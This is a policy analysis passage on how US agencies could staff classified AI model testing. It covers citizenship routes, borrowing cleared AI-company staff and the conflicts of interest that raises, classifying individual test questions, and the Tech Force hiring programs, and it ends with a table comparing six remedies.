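Immigration law already has a faster route to citizenship for people who have made an extraordinary contribution to national security. They can apply after one year of residence instead of five, but the government can use this route for no more than five people a year. It also rewards past work, so it doesn't suit someone an agency wants to hire for the first time.

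If Congress created a version for AI testers that skipped the green card queue and kept the one-year wait, a researcher from Mumbai or Shanghai could become a citizen in perhaps two years, allowing for paperwork, and then apply for a clearance. The researcher from Shanghai might still be refused one because of parents in China, so the change would help people from India, Canada and Europe most.

The government shows little sign of doing this soon. In the *National Security Memorandum on AI*, President Biden told agencies to use their legal powers to bring foreign AI experts to the United States. Trump replaced that memorandum with NSPM-11, which has no such instruction. In 2022 the House voted to exempt some people with science doctorates from the green card limits, but Congress left the exemption out of the final law.

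### Borrowing cleared staff from AI companies

AI companies employ many of the people who know most about testing frontier models. An agency could borrow some of them when a new model arrives if they already have clearances, as a few do. When OpenAI agreed in 2025 to supply its models to the nuclear weapons laboratories, it said that researchers with security clearances would advise on AI safety.

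Companies can sponsor their own staff if they hold a facility clearance and have a classified contract. Otherwise an agency has to hire the person. The institute found problems with each of the main hiring routes:

- The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets agencies borrow people and share the cost of their pay, but not from companies that work for profit.
- Agencies can hire anyone as an expert or consultant, but not to do work that their regular employees already do.
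- Schedule A, which skips the usual hiring competition, allows more kinds of work but has no way to share the cost of pay.

The Defense Department has an exchange program for company employees, and the institute suggests a similar one for AI across the government. Agencies could also sign contracts in advance with several AI companies and order help as needed. The institute's experts said such an order usually takes weeks, or at most a month or two, but the people sent would still need clearances by then.

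NSPM-11 also calls for partnerships in which the government might help AI companies with "personnel vetting". The partnerships are mainly meant to protect AI technology from theft, so this probably means helping companies screen employees who can access their models or code. A government check might reveal links to a foreign intelligence service that a private employer could not find. But passing it would not give an employee a clearance, and the memorandum doesn't say whether adjudicators could use the results later.

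Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went much further in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that leading AI laboratories would need strict government-style vetting, including security clearances for researchers. This would create a large pool of cleared AI specialists and make it harder for spies to steal the most advanced models.

A clearance requirement would exclude many researchers who can't get clearances. Suppose 2,000 people at several companies worked on the most advanced models and half were non-citizens. Clearing the other 1,000 would cost about $5 million, which is trivial for the industry. But the companies would have to move the 1,000 non-citizens to other work, and some might take their knowledge to a foreign competitor. Safety teams would lose people too, so the rule could slow the research that the testing is meant to support.

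Borrowing company staff also creates a conflict of interest. An employee who owns shares in a company would gain if its model passed a test, and might gain if a rival's model failed. Federal ethics law generally bars government employees, including special government employees, from taking part in matters that affect their finances. They can sell the shares or ask for a waiver, but few people would sell for two weeks' work.

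These personal ethics rules generally do not cover contractors' employees. The institute sees this as one reason to use contracts, but contracting does not remove the conflict of interest. Agencies would need their own cleared experts to check the contractors' work.

In a cautionary case from aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of its work certifying the 737 MAX. After two crashes killed 346 people, congressional investigators concluded in 2020 that this arrangement had weakened the agency's oversight. Some of the employees felt pressure from Boeing, which wanted the plane approved, though the employees were not necessarily dishonest.

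An agency could limit company engineers' conflicts of interest by dividing up the work of testing a model. The engineers could run their own company's model and help get the best answers from it, while government staff chose the questions and scored the answers. Using engineers from one company to judge another company's model would be harder, because the few leading developers all compete with each other.

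The arrangement also depends on politics. The Defense Department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop limits on military use of its models. In NSPM-11, Trump told agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though agencies can make exceptions of up to a year, including for testing. If a company lost its classified contracts, its employees could lose their access partway through a test.

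Nguyen, a former NSA official, writes in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (with Horowitz) that the government cannot copy the technology it buys from AI companies and needs its own means of checking it. Staff borrowed from the companies can help with that, but an agency that has nobody else is relying on the companies to check themselves.

### Classifying less

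Agencies could also classify fewer AI tests. Staff don't need a clearance to work on an unclassified test, so they wouldn't have to wait for one. Non-citizens working for contractors could take part too, as could people who are unlikely to get a clearance because they have relatives abroad.

Complaints that the government classifies too much are decades old. The 9/11 Commission found that too much secrecy had kept agencies from sharing information. In 2022 Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, told two senators that flaws in the classification system were harming national security. Officials have an incentive to overclassify because they can get into trouble for releasing a secret but rarely for classifying something harmless.

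These complaints concern government secrets in general, and nobody has published a count of AI tests that agencies classified without good reason. Small Wars Journal sees part of NSPM-11 as an indirect admission that classification and purchasing rules have left military users with older AI than the public has. That is evidence of a problem with using AI, but only indirect evidence of a problem with testing it.

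The most practical reform would be to classify individual questions instead of whole tests. Suppose a chemistry test has 200 questions and 20 of them draw on classified intelligence. Uncleared staff could run the other 180 on the day a model arrived, and a cleared team could run the 20. If the model got nearly all of the 180 wrong, the agency would have early evidence that it was weak in chemistry.

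This approach has limits because questions that are harmless individually can together reveal a secret, such as which poison an agency is worried about. President Obama's 2009 order on classification therefore allowed officials to classify a collection of unclassified facts, but it also barred them from classifying information if they seriously doubted the need. Questions about nuclear weapons are a separate problem because the law automatically makes that information secret.

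For other questions, an agency can keep a test private without classifying it, as Scale AI did with DualChem. People who handle the questions would sign a confidentiality agreement and perhaps pass a basic background check. This protection is weaker, since someone who broke the agreement would usually face dismissal or a lawsuit instead of prison, but it is probably enough for questions that are useful mainly because AI developers haven't trained on them.

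The government seems to be moving toward more secrecy. In August 2026, Tucker reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the White House was working with AI companies on secret safety measures. The Federation of American Scientists argued in October that the public needs evidence of AI safety that it can check for itself. More secrecy makes such evidence harder to provide and increases the number of jobs that require clearances.

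### Fellowships and Tech Force

Some programs bring technical people into government without changing the clearance rules. The largest is Tech Force, which OPM started in December 2025 to hire early-career workers for two-year terms. Its hires are full-time employees of their agencies, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025).

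OPM wanted 1,000 people in the first Tech Force group. It had hired about 200 by May 2026, but only ten had started work. About 60 had started by June and about 500 by mid-November, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). An Energy Department official complained in June that bringing in recruits took a long time even after Tech Force had found them. Another official blamed the federal hiring preference for veterans. FedScoop did not report how much of the delay came from background checks.

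Earlier programs were smaller. According to LawAI's *US Tech Force*, the Biden administration's AI Talent Surge hired about 250 people between October 2023 and 2024, and the US Digital Corps, a similar program for young technologists, had 70 fellows in its 2024 group. The Digital Corps graduated its largest class yet in July 2026 (Robles, 2026, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*).

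Tech Force also has a military branch, War Force. OPM's *War Force to Recruit Top Engineers to Enhance American Military Technological Dominance* describes it as a way to match software engineers with jobs at the Department of War. Jamison (2026) writes in *OPM, DOW Launch War Force Recruiting Initiative* that it aims to recruit hundreds of engineers skilled in AI and related fields. Many of them will probably need clearances.

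None of these figures shows how many people test AI models or hold clearances. Most of the recruits probably do ordinary software work. The programs show that the government can attract hundreds of technical people, and that it can take months before they start work.

The clearance process is also a poor fit for two-year jobs. Waiting 146 days for a Top Secret clearance, the executive branch average, would use up a fifth of the two years, and the average wait for contractors would use up a third. In November 2026 a member of the House proposed a quicker route from technology fellowships to permanent jobs (Newhouse, 2026, *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*). Such a law would let an agency keep people it had already paid to clear, which may be worth more than hiring new ones slightly faster.

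### The case for keeping the present rules

Some of what AI testers learn, such as a method for making a biological weapon, would stay dangerous for decades, and a leak could not be reversed. Waiting eight months for a tester delays the work, but clearing the wrong person may do damage that the government can't undo.

Technical staff can do as much harm as the experts they support. Jack Teixeira, a computer technician in the Air National Guard, had a TS/SCI clearance because he maintained systems that carried intelligence. He posted hundreds of pages of classified documents to an online chat group, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison. An engineer who maintains the computers for a classified AI test could have similar access.

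The risk also grows with the number of people. At an invented rate of one serious leak a year per 10,000 cleared people, a team of 20 would have a 0.2 percent chance of a leak in a year, and a reserve of 200 who could all see the same material would have a chance of about 2 percent. Need-to-know restrictions would therefore matter in a large reserve.

Special treatment for AI specialists is also hard to justify to others waiting for clearances, since a shipyard may need a cleared submarine engineer just as urgently. Faster clearances would not have filled any jobs at the US testing center in late September, when it wasn't hiring.

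These are good reasons not to lower the standard for a clearance. They are weaker objections to doing the same checks earlier or shortening the wait for an adjudicator once a file is finished, because neither change would clear anyone the present rules would refuse. Splitting the work and classifying questions one by one could even reduce the number of people who see secrets.

The table compares the six remedies. The speeds are rough estimates that assume the government has already made any necessary changes to its rules.

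| Remedy | Stage it shortens | Speed | People it could reach | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear people in advance | None, but the wait comes before the emergency | Days to weeks once members have clearances | Citizens who can pass and are willing to serve, perhaps a few hundred | An unused Cold War reserve, and a 2026 order with no visible result by December |
| Split the work | None, but fewer people need clearances | Immediate for the uncleared part | Almost anyone, including non-citizens | The nuclear safeguard for Claude, which took more than a year |
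| Faster processing, interim access and common drug rules | Investigation and adjudication | About four months with a fast track, or weeks with an interim clearance | Citizens only, including some whom stricter agencies turn away over past drug use | Interim clearances work for some jobs, but USIS shows the danger of rushing |
| Admit more non-citizens | Citizenship | Months for wider access, about two years or more for citizenship and a clearance | Mostly people from allied and friendly countries | Several past programs, none of them for AI testing |
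| Borrow cleared company staff | Hiring, and clearance if they already have one | Weeks under a contract signed in advance | Cleared citizens at AI companies, number unknown | OpenAI has cleared researchers, but conflicts of interest remain |
| Classify less | All of them | Immediate | Almost anyone, except for nuclear weapons data and sensitive intelligence | DualChem stayed private without classification |
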